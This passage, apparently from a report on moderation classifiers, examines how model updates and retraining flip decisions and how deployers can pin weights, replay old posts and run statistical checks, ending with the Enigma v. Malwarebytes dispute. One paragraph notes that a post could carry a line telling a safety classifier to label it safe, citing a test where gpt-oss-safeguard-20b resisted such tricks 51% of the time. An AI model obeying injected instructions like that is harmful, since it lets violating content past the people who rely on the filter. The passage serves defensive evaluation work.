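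The table also shows roughly how much training matters when the policy stays the same. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b by training gpt-oss-120b further, and the share of fully correct items rose by 13.8 percentage points. The two models must therefore have labelled at least 13.8% of the items differently under at least one policy. An ordinary update would probably change fewer labels, since this training was meant to teach the model a new task.

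OpenAI acknowledges that its gpt-oss-safeguard models are slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. The models accept only text. Their written reasoning can misstate the policy, so moderators have to check even convincing explanations against the policy itself.

### One clause, two readings

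Suppose the volunteers at the recovery forum add the words "no medical advice" to their policy. A member then writes, "If you've been purging, get your potassium checked before you start running again." One model might apply the rule to any health recommendation and block the post. Another might apply it only to diagnosing or treating a particular person, and allow the post because it just tells people to get a test. Both models' explanations could quote the same three words. If an update moved the classifier from the narrow reading to the broad one, the forum would start blocking helpful posts like this one even though nobody had edited the policy.

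The volunteers can prevent some of this by writing a more detailed policy. In its user guide, OpenAI recommends including examples close to the boundary, avoiding words such as "generally", and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Its sample policy on dangerous activities for teenagers explicitly allows advice to contact poison control after an overdose, which a model could reasonably block if the policy only banned medical advice. The sample policy also prohibits instructions for piercing an ear at home, even if they are presented as safety steps.

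Adding detail to a policy helps only up to a point. Early tests suggested that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although it can handle about 10,000.

Providers can train models to follow a policy's wording more closely. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a small policy-following classifier from the company Zentropi, trained on identical content with opposite labels under different policies so that it could not succeed by memorising which content is bad. The aim was for it to follow unambiguous instructions precisely, which presumably helps less when a clause is only three words long. The paper also cites research in which changing only the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run, made moderation decisions inconsistent. Retraining a classifier on the same data might therefore change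 what it counts as "medical advice".

### Clauses from training and clauses the deployer adds

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, measured how well three existing classifiers, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver, enforce a policy clause that their training did not cover. They tested the classifiers on exchanges between users and chatbots. The policy banned harmful content, and the added clause also banned agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the chatbot's answer contained nothing harmful. "Sure, I'll help you with that" would violate this clause if the user had asked for help with a poisoning.

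Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were trained only on categories of harmful content. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, their recall on the added clause was about 12 points lower than on the clauses they were trained on. WildGuard's training had covered such agreements, and its recall on the clause was 0.91. The clause was therefore not especially hard to enforce, and the gap for the other two classifiers probably came from their training.

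Sandoval and Topcu then corrected the classifiers' decisions without retraining them. Their method reads a classifier's internal state, the numbers it computes before giving a verdict, and estimates the probability that the verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy. It reverses the verdict if a conflict is more likely than not. It uses separate estimators for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" lets a violation through and a wrong "unsafe" blocks harmless content. This brought recall on the added clause to within 1.8 points of recall on the learned clauses. It made almost no difference to WildGuard, which already enforced the clause well.

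The correction seems to have had little effect specific to the added clause. It recovered missed violations of every kind at about the same rate, and recall rose more for the added clause because Beaver had missed more of its violations. Recall also improved on the second dataset, WildGuardMix, but a gap remained. The labels for training and scoring came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human annotators on about 92% of the PKU-SafeRLHF items.

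The 12-point gap means that enforcement of a deployer's own clause can depend on whether the provider's training covers it. If a new version of a classifier were trained on examples of agreements to help, it could block around 12 more of every 100 violations of this clause. If the provider dropped those examples from a later version, about as many could start getting through. These estimates are rough because the experiment compared clauses and classifiers, not successive versions of one classifier, and tested only one added clause, in English. None of the three classifiers takes the deployer's policy as input, so the gap may be smaller for a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, which does.

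In a small retraining experiment in the same study, Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 examples after it had been missing disinformation. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but the share of acceptable items it blocked also rose, from 4.7% to 7.5%. On 1,290 held-out items, each of five training runs changed between 4 and 8 verdicts from right to wrong and between 3 and 8 from wrong to right. At most about 1% of the verdicts changed, but a training run lasted only around six minutes.

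### What stored weights leave open

If a deployer stores a classifier's weights, the provider cannot retrain that copy, point its model name to a different model or shut it down. AWS's numbered guardrail versions appear to offer less protection against such changes because they store the deployer's settings rather than the model weights. However, the same weights can still produce different decisions if other parts of the system change.

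The prompt format is one such thing. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on a particular layout for policy, content and reasoning, and the software that runs the model usually applies this layout automatically. The deployer can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high. Other software may edit the prompt. The documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper from Mozilla.ai that appends a short instruction to the deployer's policy, so that the answer ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". An update to this wrapper could change the full prompt without changing the policy or the weights.

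Compressing weights to a lower numerical precision can also flip decisions near the boundary, as the experiments on compressed models showed. A deployer that wants to keep its classifier fixed should therefore record the precision, the version of the serving software, and a checksum of the weights file.

Sampling can change a classifier's decisions even when the policy and weights stay the same. A reasoning model writes one token at a time, usually choosing at random among the likely ones, so its reasoning can lead to different labels for the same post on different days. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but some models don't allow it. Sandoval and Topcu found that GPT-5-Nano always ran at a temperature of 1, even though they had requested 0, so they stored its labels and reused them. A forum can do this only for posts it has already labeled. CoPE avoids the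 problem by answering with a single token, 0 or 1, whose probability the deployer can read directly.

Many deployers will use a host because they lack suitable hardware, and they can then see less of the setup. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, lists the model as "Version: 2" under the same name as OpenAI's original release. Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, offers the model under a name with no version. Triton AI's *Safety and security* tells developers to keep their policy in version control and log each decision, but it doesn't tell them to record which weights or settings produced the decision.

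### A host replaces Llama Guard

Groq, which hosts other developers' models, has twice replaced the safety classifier it offered, each time retiring a version of Meta's Llama Guard. According to Groq's *Model Deprecation*, the company emailed users on May 9, 2025 that it would shut down Llama Guard 3 on June 6, and recommended Llama Guard 4. On February 10, 2026, it emailed them that it would shut down Llama Guard 4 on March 5, and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Deployers had 28 days' notice the first time and 23 the second, compared with the 182 days OpenAI gave for text-moderation.

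The second replacement was a different kind of classifier, but the first could look like a routine upgrade because the old and new models both use a list of 14 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to turn the probability of the model's first token into a score and apply a threshold. A deployer that did this would have needed to check its threshold on the new model.

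| | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | 14 categories learned in training | A policy the deployer supplies |
| Input | Text and images | Text only |
| Output | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Reasoning, then a label in the format the policy requests |

A company that had relied on the 14 categories had no written policy to carry over. It had 23 days to write one, test it and change the software that read the classifier's answers. OpenAI suggests compressing each category of a long policy to 300 to 600 tokens. Fourteen categories would then take 4,200 to 8,400 tokens. The model can process that many, but it is about ten times the length that worked best in early tests. The company could instead check each category in a separate request, but that could take up to 14 times as many requests. If it had also used Llama Guard 4 to check images,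 it needed another classifier for those.

Changing only the model's name in the code would have been the most dangerous shortcut, because the new model would have received posts with no policy to apply. Software that blocked a post only when the answer began with "unsafe" might then have passed nearly everything, since nothing would have told the new model to use that word. A short test would reveal this, and Groq advised customers to test replacements thoroughly.

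Even a careful move from Llama Guard 4 to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would probably have changed many decisions. Zentropi tested both models under the same written policies and published the results with *CoPE-B-A4B*, the description of its newest classifier. Llama Guard 4 caught 36% of violating sexual content and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89%. For harassment, the figures were 44% and 79%. Zentropi sells a competing classifier and designed the test around custom policies, which puts Llama Guard 4 at a disadvantage because its categories are fixed. However, a deployer with its own policy faces much the same conditions.

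Groq handled the notice reasonably well in some respects. It wrote to users, gave a date, named a successor and kept the old model working in the meantime. But its general procedure allows automatic upgrades, in which requests for an old model go to the new one for a time before they start to fail. Groq did this for five weeks when it replaced Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B. It does not mention an automatic upgrade for either Llama Guard model. This was fortunate for the second replacement, because an automatic upgrade would have sent the new model requests that contained no policy.

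Nobody retrained Llama Guard 4 in this case. Meta had published the weights, so deployers could have kept the same classifier by finding another host or running it themselves. Deployers without the staff or hardware to do that within 23 days had little more control than customers of a closed service.

### The cost of pinning

A classifier with fixed weights cannot learn from new cases. Members of the recovery forum may invent code words for self-harm methods, and people who want to share methods may find spellings that the classifier misses. A hosted provider can collect such cases from many customers and retrain its classifier. The volunteers see only their own forum and may not recognise a new code word until someone explains it.

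Policy-following classifiers reduce this drawback, because the volunteers can add a new word to the policy on the day they learn it, but editing the policy cannot fix every weakness. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick its models into printing "access granted" against their instructions, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted only 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was based on. The test covered chat rather than classification, but a post could similarly contain a line telling the classifier to label it safe. This weakness remains for anyone who pins the weights, and attackers can practise on their own copy.

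A new kind of abuse that gets past the classifier is also hard to notice, because it doesn't change the number of blocked posts. Sandoval and Topcu simulated this by gradually feeding Llama Guard 3 more content from harm categories that their estimators had not seen. Their monitor, which uses the classifier's internal state, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs where nothing had changed.

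After an alarm, the researchers labelled new examples and updated the small estimators, leaving the classifier unchanged. This restored performance to within 5 points of its earlier level in 79 of 100 cases and required a median of 600 labelled items. A few volunteers could label 600 posts in a weekend or two, but they would have to do it for each new problem, and someone would have to run the monitor. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, which deployers get with stored weights but not through an ordinary API. With only the classifier's confidence score as input, the estimators caught far fewer of the violations the classifier missed.

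Hardware is a further cost. Zentropi says that CoPE-B fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is data-centre equipment, whereas the earlier CoPE-A could run on a consumer card. To save computing power, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its slower Safety Reasoner, and it recommends a similar arrangement to deployers. This arrangement can undo part of the benefit of pinning. If the forum used omni-moderation-latest to choose which posts to send to its stored copy of gpt-oss-safeguard, an update to the alias could change which posts the pinned model received.

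### Whether policy-following services fix the model too

In May 2026, Zentropi described its move from CoPE-A to CoPE-B, a rare case of a provider explaining what an update means for written policies. Zentropi tells deployers that CoPE-B needs a different prompt format, that old thresholds will not transfer directly because the new model is more confident on average, and that policies tuned for CoPE-A may need new wording. It recommends testing these changes on labelled examples. An unchanged policy could therefore produce different decisions after the update, and the deployer could have to reword it to restore the old ones.

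In the published results, the F1 score for sexual content fell from 0.95 with CoPE-A to 0.81 with CoPE-B. Precision dropped from 0.98 to 0.69, while recall rose from 0.93 to 0.98. On a test set with 100 violating posts, CoPE-A would have caught 93 and wrongly flagged about 2 others, while CoPE-B would have caught 98 and wrongly flagged about 44. A dating site that looked only at the average F1 score across seven types of harm would have expected almost no change, because that average rose from 0.80 to 0.81.

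Zentropi says deployers can address this regression by writing a policy that better matches their own labelled examples. That may well work, but it leaves each deployer to repair its policy after Zentropi changed the model. Zentropi did disclose the problem, which is more than most providers have done. Deployers that run the weights themselves can stay on CoPE-A, because Zentropi published the two models under separate names.

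The effect on customers of Zentropi's hosted service is less clear. They save each policy as a "labeler version" with its own ID. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a guide to using the service with the open-source moderation tool Coop, says that CoPE-A powers the integration and gives an example rule that applies to scores above 0.8. It does not specify whether a labeler version is also tied to a particular model. If Zentropi ran an existing labeler version on CoPE-B, the same rule could flag different posts even though the ID had not changed.

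Moonbounce, another service that lets deployers define their own labels, makes a stronger promise. Every request must include the ID of a published version, the service never substitutes the latest one, and, in Moonbounce's words, "nothing shifts under you". Its guide to versions adds that as long as a deployer keeps sending the same ID, it will get the behaviour it tested. Taken literally, this promise requires Moonbounce to freeze the model as well as the label. But Moonbounce describes a version as a snapshot of the label and does not mention the model. A customer who depends on the promise should ask Moonbounce to confirm in writing that it covers the model.

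### Who chooses the date

A deployer that holds the weights decides when the classifier changes. ROOST, which develops open-source safety tools, says that teams using CoPE-B "stay in charge of what counts as harmful" on their platforms. Teams do control the written policy, but they have less control over how the model applies it.

  

If the volunteers at the recovery forum switch from one stored model to another and the decision on the relapse post changes, they can no longer say that the change took them by surprise, because they chose when to switch and could have compared the models on old posts first. They also become partly responsible for the harm that a serious error lets through if they keep using a model for two years after its developer published a fix.

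The developer is still responsible for reporting what only it can know, such as what it changed in training and where its own tests got worse. Without Zentropi's figures for sexual content, a deployer could pick a sensible date for the move and still not know what to test. A forum that uses open weights through a host has less control than the licence suggests, because Groq can give the volunteers 23 days to change both the OpenAI model they use and the policy they wrote for it.

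## Measuring what an update changes, and testing for it

If the volunteers at the recovery forum have both versions of the classifier and some old posts, they can find out what an update will change before they accept it. Researchers have measured such changes in several ways, mostly on small open models, because few outsiders have access to both versions of a commercial one.

### An old threshold on a new model

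In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a deployer keeps its detector and threshold but the underlying language model changes. Their detectors were probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They trained each probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and set its threshold to flag 1% of the benign ones. Then they replaced the language model with its successor and reran the same prompts with the same probe and threshold.

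The 18 tests covered 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, with two of the updates tested again on a second dataset. In ten tests, the update at least doubled the share of benign prompts flagged. In one, the share fell by more than half, and in the other seven it stayed between half and double its earlier value.

The largest increase came with the change from Mistral 7B's base version to its instruction-following version. The share of benign prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so at least 14 of every 100 benign prompts went from unflagged to flagged. A standard accuracy check would have missed this, because the probe's AUROC (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one) fell by only 0.0058. Like the precision-recall measure that OpenAI used when announcing omni-moderation, AUROC does not depend on the threshold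 for flagging a prompt.

Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests, which all started from base models. A provider would rarely make such a large change to a classifier already in use. The second nine tests included four updates that look more like ordinary product releases, in which one instruction-following model replaced another.

| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
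|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.25 | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

After the Mistral release, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, although its AUROC barely moved. A deployer would have received fewer complaints about wrongly blocked messages and might have welcomed the update. After the Qwen release, the false positive rate was almost unchanged, but the probe caught about 5 fewer of every 100 harmful prompts. A deployer checking only benign content would not have noticed this drop.

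Four releases are too few to estimate how often this happens. The Llama release also changed the standing text that accompanies each prompt, so the weights may not account for the whole effect. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study that used a 5% threshold and also found that rankings stayed stable while thresholds drifted. In that study, updates to models already trained to follow instructions moved the threshold less than updates to base models did.

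Most of the drift came from a change in the average and spread of the scores. Shire and Kim adjusted the old scores of the benign prompts to the new average and spread, and calculated how many would exceed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cases, but in only 17 of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially. A new threshold should therefore fix much of the problem. When they reset the threshold using 1,000 stored benign prompts, the false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group.

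Resetting the threshold restores the rate but may not restore the old decisions. With the new threshold, the updated Mistral probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

This is good evidence that a threshold can fail while a ranking measure stays steady, but weaker evidence about how often commercial classifiers fail this way. Shire and Kim chose the twofold limits after seeing their first results. They also deliberately did not adjust the probe, whereas a provider that retrains a classifier can adjust its scores before release. They excluded successive versions of Llama Guard, the most obvious real example, because Meta had changed the hazard categories between releases.

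### One update, different results for different deployers

Some deployers use a general-purpose language model as their classifier and write the policy into the prompt. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested this approach on five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. Each model labeled 1,000 web comments and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. Every pairing of an older model with a newer one counted as a possible update, which gave ten updates and, across the four prompts and two datasets, 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons, and by more than five percentage points in 33 of those 47.

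Moving from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the web comments by about 12 points, averaged over the four prompts, and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by about 17. A provider that tested only on general web comments would have seen a clear improvement, even though the classifier had become much worse for a deployer moderating arguments between programmers.

The update's effect also depended on the prompt. Between two snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the web comments fell by 9.6 points with a one-line instruction. With a prompt that included two labelled examples, it rose by 4.1 points according to the paper's results table, or 5.1 according to its text. Two deployers with the same rule and content but different prompts could therefore have disagreed about whether the update was good.

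Accuracy is a weak measure for the web comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A classifier that labeled everything non-toxic would have been 95.9% accurate, better than any of the 20 combinations of model and prompt. The results for individual items are more informative. Overall, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. On GitHub, 90% of the predictions that did so were for toxic discussions that the newer model missed.

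Ma and colleagues also ran each item 20 times, with some randomness, to see whether items went wrong mainly where the model's answers had varied. Items whose labels changed did tend to have more variable answers, but in 63.8% of the cases that went from right to wrong, the model had given the same answer all 20 times. A deployer that tested only posts near its threshold would probably miss many such flips.

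These models are old, and some of the ten updates skipped intermediate versions, so the percentages probably overstate what a routine update does today. The difference between the two datasets is more likely to hold up, and it is a good reason for deployers to test on their own content.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining can flip decisions even if the provider changes nothing on purpose. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They discarded five models that did worse than a public reference model. The remaining 35 did not all agree on 34.2% of the test items. For a second classifier, with 16 models left after the same screening, the figure was 23.9%.

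An update would flip far fewer decisions, because it replaces one model with another, whereas the 34.2% covers any disagreement among 35 models. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of items for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. A deployer of these classifiers could have expected roughly this flip rate if the provider had rerun the training.

Even 8.3% is probably high for an ordinary forum, where most posts are easier to classify than the ones in these datasets. The researchers chose datasets designed to be difficult, and on three of the four, the reference model for the first classifier was only 58% to 68% accurate. On the fourth, where it was 83% accurate, two models disagreed on 6.8% of items.

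Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who decide 34% of their cases by flipping a coin, and argue that this violates freedom of expression and fair procedure. The comparison exaggerates the randomness, since on the disputed items about 86% of the models gave one answer and 14% gave the other. Their stronger point is that nobody can tell by examining a single model which of its decisions depended on the seed, so a user who appeals against one of these decisions cannot show that it was arbitrary.

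Models also sometimes disagreed about statements on which every human annotator had agreed, so the disagreements were not confined to borderline content. They disagreed more about statements concerning some groups than others. For the first classifier, models gave conflicting labels to 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements hostile to women or men. For the second, they gave conflicting labels to racist statements more than twice as often as to statements hostile to women or men.

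### Training a successor to change fewer decisions

Providers can reduce flips when they retrain. Researchers usually count negative flips, which are items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main methods. A provider can train the new model partly to imitate the old one (distillation), combine several models so that the quirks of any one matter less, or include a limit on negative flips in the training objective. It can also keep the old model running and, for each item, choose between the two models' predictions or combine them. That could preserve more of the old decisions, but the provider has to pay to run both models.

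All of these methods could help deployers, but a limit on negative flips protects only decisions that the provider considers correct. If the provider's annotators label posts like the one about the relapse as violating, the limit will not stop a new classifier from blocking them. A limit on all flips would protect the forum's decision, but it would also preserve the old classifier's errors.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, suggests that adding classes makes an update riskier because it leaves less room between neighbouring classes, so a small shift can flip even confident, correct predictions. Mistral's move from nine moderation categories to eleven looks similar, but the effect may be weaker because its classifier scores each category separately instead of choosing one.

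Predicting which items will flip would take less computation than running both models on everything, but it seems to be hard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when a language model answers, on three kinds of task, and found no universal predictor of which items would get worse. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for retrained chemistry models. Training one extra model and checking where the two disagreed predicted flips better than a single model's own uncertainty did on every dataset tested. A provider could do the same before a release and warn deployers about the kinds of content most likely to flip. A deployer that cannot train the classifier has to compare the old and new versions directly.

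### Building the replay set

To build a replay set for the comparison, the forum needs a log of each post's text, scores and decision, along with the threshold, policy text and model in use at the time. It has to keep some of the posts the classifier passed as well as those it blocked, because every newly blocked post will be one it used to pass. Moderators tend to save only the blocked posts, since those are the ones members complain about.

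*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber tests changes to the filters on its AI agents. A new version has to pass on three pools of examples: clear cases that every version should get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. Uber usually changes the policy and keeps the classifier, the reverse of the forum's situation, but the test works equally well when the classifier changes. Pal and colleagues also keep near-duplicates and messages from the same conversation together, so that an example used to adjust the policy does not reappear in slightly different form in the test that approves it. The forum should do the same if it uses some old posts to choose a new threshold and others to check it.

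Posts that scored close to the threshold are the most likely to flip, so the replay set should contain extra posts of this kind. They then make up a larger share of the replay set than of the forum's traffic, and the volunteers have to correct for this. Suppose 2,000 of the forum's last 100,000 posts scored between 0.70 and 0.90. The volunteers draw 500 posts at random from those 2,000 and another 500 at random from the other 98,000.

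| Old score | Posts in the log | Posts tested | Flips in the test | Estimated flips in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 500 | 60 | 240 |
| Below 0.70 or above 0.90 | 98,000 | 500 | 1 | 196 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 61 | 436 |

The raw flip rate in the test is 6.1%, but the estimate for the whole log is about 0.4%. Almost half of that estimate comes from a single post, so the volunteers should test more posts from the larger group before trusting the estimate. They would have missed the flips in that group if they had tested only the posts near the threshold.

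The replay set also goes out of date. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set, which makes results comparable over time, and on a fresh one that reflects how traffic has changed. On the recovery forum, the fresh set would contain this month's code words.

### Running both models and judging the flips

The old and new classifiers should receive the same posts, policy text and settings. Running the old classifier twice helps estimate random variation. If the two runs differ on 5 of 2,000 posts, about that many differences between the old and new classifiers could also be random.

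The drift statistic in *RADE*, *D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)], extends the flip rate to more than two outcomes. Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* of the whole system does with item *x*. Many deployers have an option between publishing and blocking. On a forum that publishes, holds or removes posts, a post that goes from "hold" to "remove" counts towards *D*, even though both classifiers classified it as a violation. *RADE* acknowledges that *D* does not measure score changes that leave the outcome the same. If a post's score falls from 0.95 to 0.81 and the threshold is 0.80, *D* does not change, but one more small drop would release the post. The volunteers should therefore compare the scores as well as the decisions.

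People then have to judge the flips, since the statistic does not show which classifier was right. They should see the posts in random order, each with the forum's rule, without knowing which classifier blocked it. Otherwise a volunteer who dislikes the new classifier may find fault with everything it changed. Two people should judge each post independently, because moderators often disagree about these cases.

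A company with many flips can use a language model for the first pass. At Uber, a stronger model reads the policy and the conversation without seeing the filter's decision, and makes its own. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both models can make the same mistake. For the same reason, the volunteers should read a few posts on which the old and new classifiers agreed.

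### A worked example with 2,000 posts

Suppose the volunteers replay 2,000 randomly chosen posts. The new classifier blocks 30 that the old one passed and passes 20 that the old one blocked. They want to know whether the new classifier is stricter overall.

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of yes-or-no decisions on the same items, uses only the flips. If the update had no overall direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the volunteers would expect about 25 of each. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

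(30 − 20)² ÷ (30 + 20) = 2.0

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, which means a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the volunteers' results do not show that the new classifier is stricter or more lenient. A split of 32 to 18 would have just met the cut-off.

The update still changed 50 decisions. McNemar's test detects only a shift in the overall block rate, so a manager who reads "no significant difference" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the update changed nothing. The flip rate is 2.5% (95% confidence interval about 1.9% to 3.3%), which would be about 25,000 changed decisions a day on a platform that checks a million items daily.

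An overall result can also hide opposite shifts in different topics. Suppose the volunteers sort the 50 flips by subject.

| Topic | Newly blocked | Newly passed | Statistic | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse and treatment | 15 | 1 | 12.25 | 0.0005 |
| Everything else | 15 | 19 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| All posts | 30 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The new classifier is stricter about relapse, which is the subject the forum exists to discuss. The volunteers could send posts about relapse to a person or, if the classifier reads a written rule, rewrite theirs. Raising the threshold for all posts would be a bad solution because it would also let through more posts on other topics.

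A deployer should make the same comparison for languages, dialects and groups of users, where it can do so without collecting sensitive data it doesn't need. *RADE* proposes that a limit on serious errors hold for every affected group as well as on average. But a deployer that runs 20 comparisons should expect about one *p*-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. If a result is surprising, it can draw a new sample from that group and test again.

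### What zero flips can show

Suppose the volunteers replay 2,000 random posts and find no flips. The true flip rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare flips. If the rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no flips in 2,000 posts is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.15%, so 0.15% is the 95% upper bound on the flip rate. When a sample contains no flips, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of posts.

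Whether 0.15% is acceptable depends on the deployer's size. The forum gets 200 posts a day, so it could have up to about two flips a week, which the volunteers can probably handle. A platform with a million items a day could have 1,500 flips a day and still see none in this test. To lower the upper bound to 100 a day, it would have to replay about 30,000 random items and find no flips.

The bound is much weaker for a small topic. If only 100 of the 2,000 posts are about relapse and none of them flips, the upper bound for that topic is about 3%. The calculation also assumes that the volunteers drew the posts at random from traffic that resembles future traffic. A set of 2,000 clear cases, like the first of Uber's three pools, could produce zero flips even if the update changed the decisions on many harder cases.

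### Parallel running and a way back

Testing on old posts can't show how the new classifier will treat next week's arguments. The next step is shadow mode, in which both classifiers run on live posts but only the old one's decisions are enforced. The deployer pays for two classifiers for a while, but the untested one can't remove anyone's posts. Uber runs new policies this way on a sample of its traffic, then applies the new version's decisions to a limited share before switching over completely.

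The limited stage is useful because members may respond to decisions by appealing, rewording their posts or leaving, none of which happens in shadow mode. The forum could let the new classifier decide on one post in twenty, and track appeals and member reports. A volunteer should also read a sample of the posts the new classifier allowed, since members will not report every post it wrongly allowed.

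The deployer should decide in advance what result would stop the rollout, because fair limits are much harder to set after a team has spent two weeks preparing the switch. Pal and colleagues require a new version to meet fixed limits on missed violations, wrongful blocks, reliability and speed.

If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and restores the earlier version of the policy. A deployer going back to an old classifier has to restore its threshold, policy text and prompt format along with the model, because the old model with a new threshold is a third configuration that nobody has tested. The volunteers should save all four together. They should also run the old classifier on whatever the new one removed.

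If the provider has already announced the old classifier's retirement, the volunteers can use the remaining weeks to adjust the threshold, rewrite the rule or look for another provider.

### When the test is impossible

The procedure needs the old classifier, and a provider can remove it without warning, as Google did on its paid API when it redirected the March preview of Gemini. The volunteers can partly replace it with stored decisions, by sending old posts to the new classifier and comparing its decisions with their log. If they called an alias, though, the log may mix decisions from several models. They also cannot find out how the old classifier would have treated new posts, and they lose shadow mode and the option of returning to the old classifier.

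A deployer that keeps scores but deletes the content cannot replay anything. Shire and Kim likewise say that resetting a threshold requires the stored prompts. But there are good reasons to delete content. A member who posted about her relapse and later removed the post would not expect the volunteers to keep using it to test software. Uber keeps only a sample of its content for replay, redacts or minimises it, restricts who can read it, and deletes it after a set period. The forum could also ask members for permission or write invented posts that resemble real ones. Invented posts are safer to keep, but the volunteers will tend to write cases they already have in mind, which makes these posts a poor basis for estimating the flip rate.

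A deployer that gets no notice of updates does not know when to run the test. It can look for updates itself by sending the same few hundred posts to the classifier every day and recording the scores. If an update flips 2.5% of decisions, a random set of 200 posts has a 99% chance of containing at least one flip. If it flips only 0.15%, the chance is about 26%. But retraining will usually shift many scores slightly, and the volunteers can notice that even when no decision changes. Invented posts work well enough here because the volunteers only need to know that something has changed.

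A daily check of this kind costs almost nothing on a free service. It also gives the volunteers a dated record of the old classifier's scores, which they will need if the old classifier is gone by the time they notice the update. But they will notice it up to a day late, and by then the new classifier's scores will already have determined how that day's posts were handled.

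## Enigma v. Malwarebytes: a US court case over changed blocking criteria

A daily check can reveal that a classifier has changed, but it doesn't entitle anyone to compensation for the resulting changes in decisions. A US federal statute protects providers of filtering tools from many lawsuits over what those tools block. Enigma Software Group tested the limits of this protection by suing Malwarebytes, a competitor that had changed its definition of unwanted software and begun blocking Enigma's products.

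### New criteria after eight years

Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell programs that find and remove malicious software, or malware. From 2008 to 2016, neither company's program flagged the other's. Malwarebytes also looked for "potentially unwanted programs", a looser category that included software with deceptive advertising. In late 2016 it revised the category's criteria to include any program that, in its view, users did not seem to like, according to *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Malwarebytes' software immediately began to flag Enigma's two most popular products, SpyHunter and RegHunter.

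Malwarebytes had announced the change, and Judge Patrick Bumatay reproduced the announcement in his dissent from a later Ninth Circuit opinion in the same case, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023). Malwarebytes gave eight criteria for listing a program, including mostly negative user feedback and difficulty removing the program. It said it would sometimes list a program that did not neatly fit the criteria, and it reserved the right to change them "without prior notice or announcements". Jigsaw later gave Perspective's users much the same warning about their scores.

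The companies disagreed about the reason for the change. Malwarebytes said that Enigma's programs were "scareware", which presents harmless files as alarming to convince people their computers have problems. Enigma alleged that the new criteria were a pretext for attacking a competitor. It also alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating for Enigma's lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a software review website that Enigma said earned commissions on Malwarebytes' sales. Malwarebytes' users could supposedly exclude a program from scans, but Enigma alleged that the default settings effectively prevented this.

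The dispute escalated in December 2016, when Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's websites as malicious, but later stopped.

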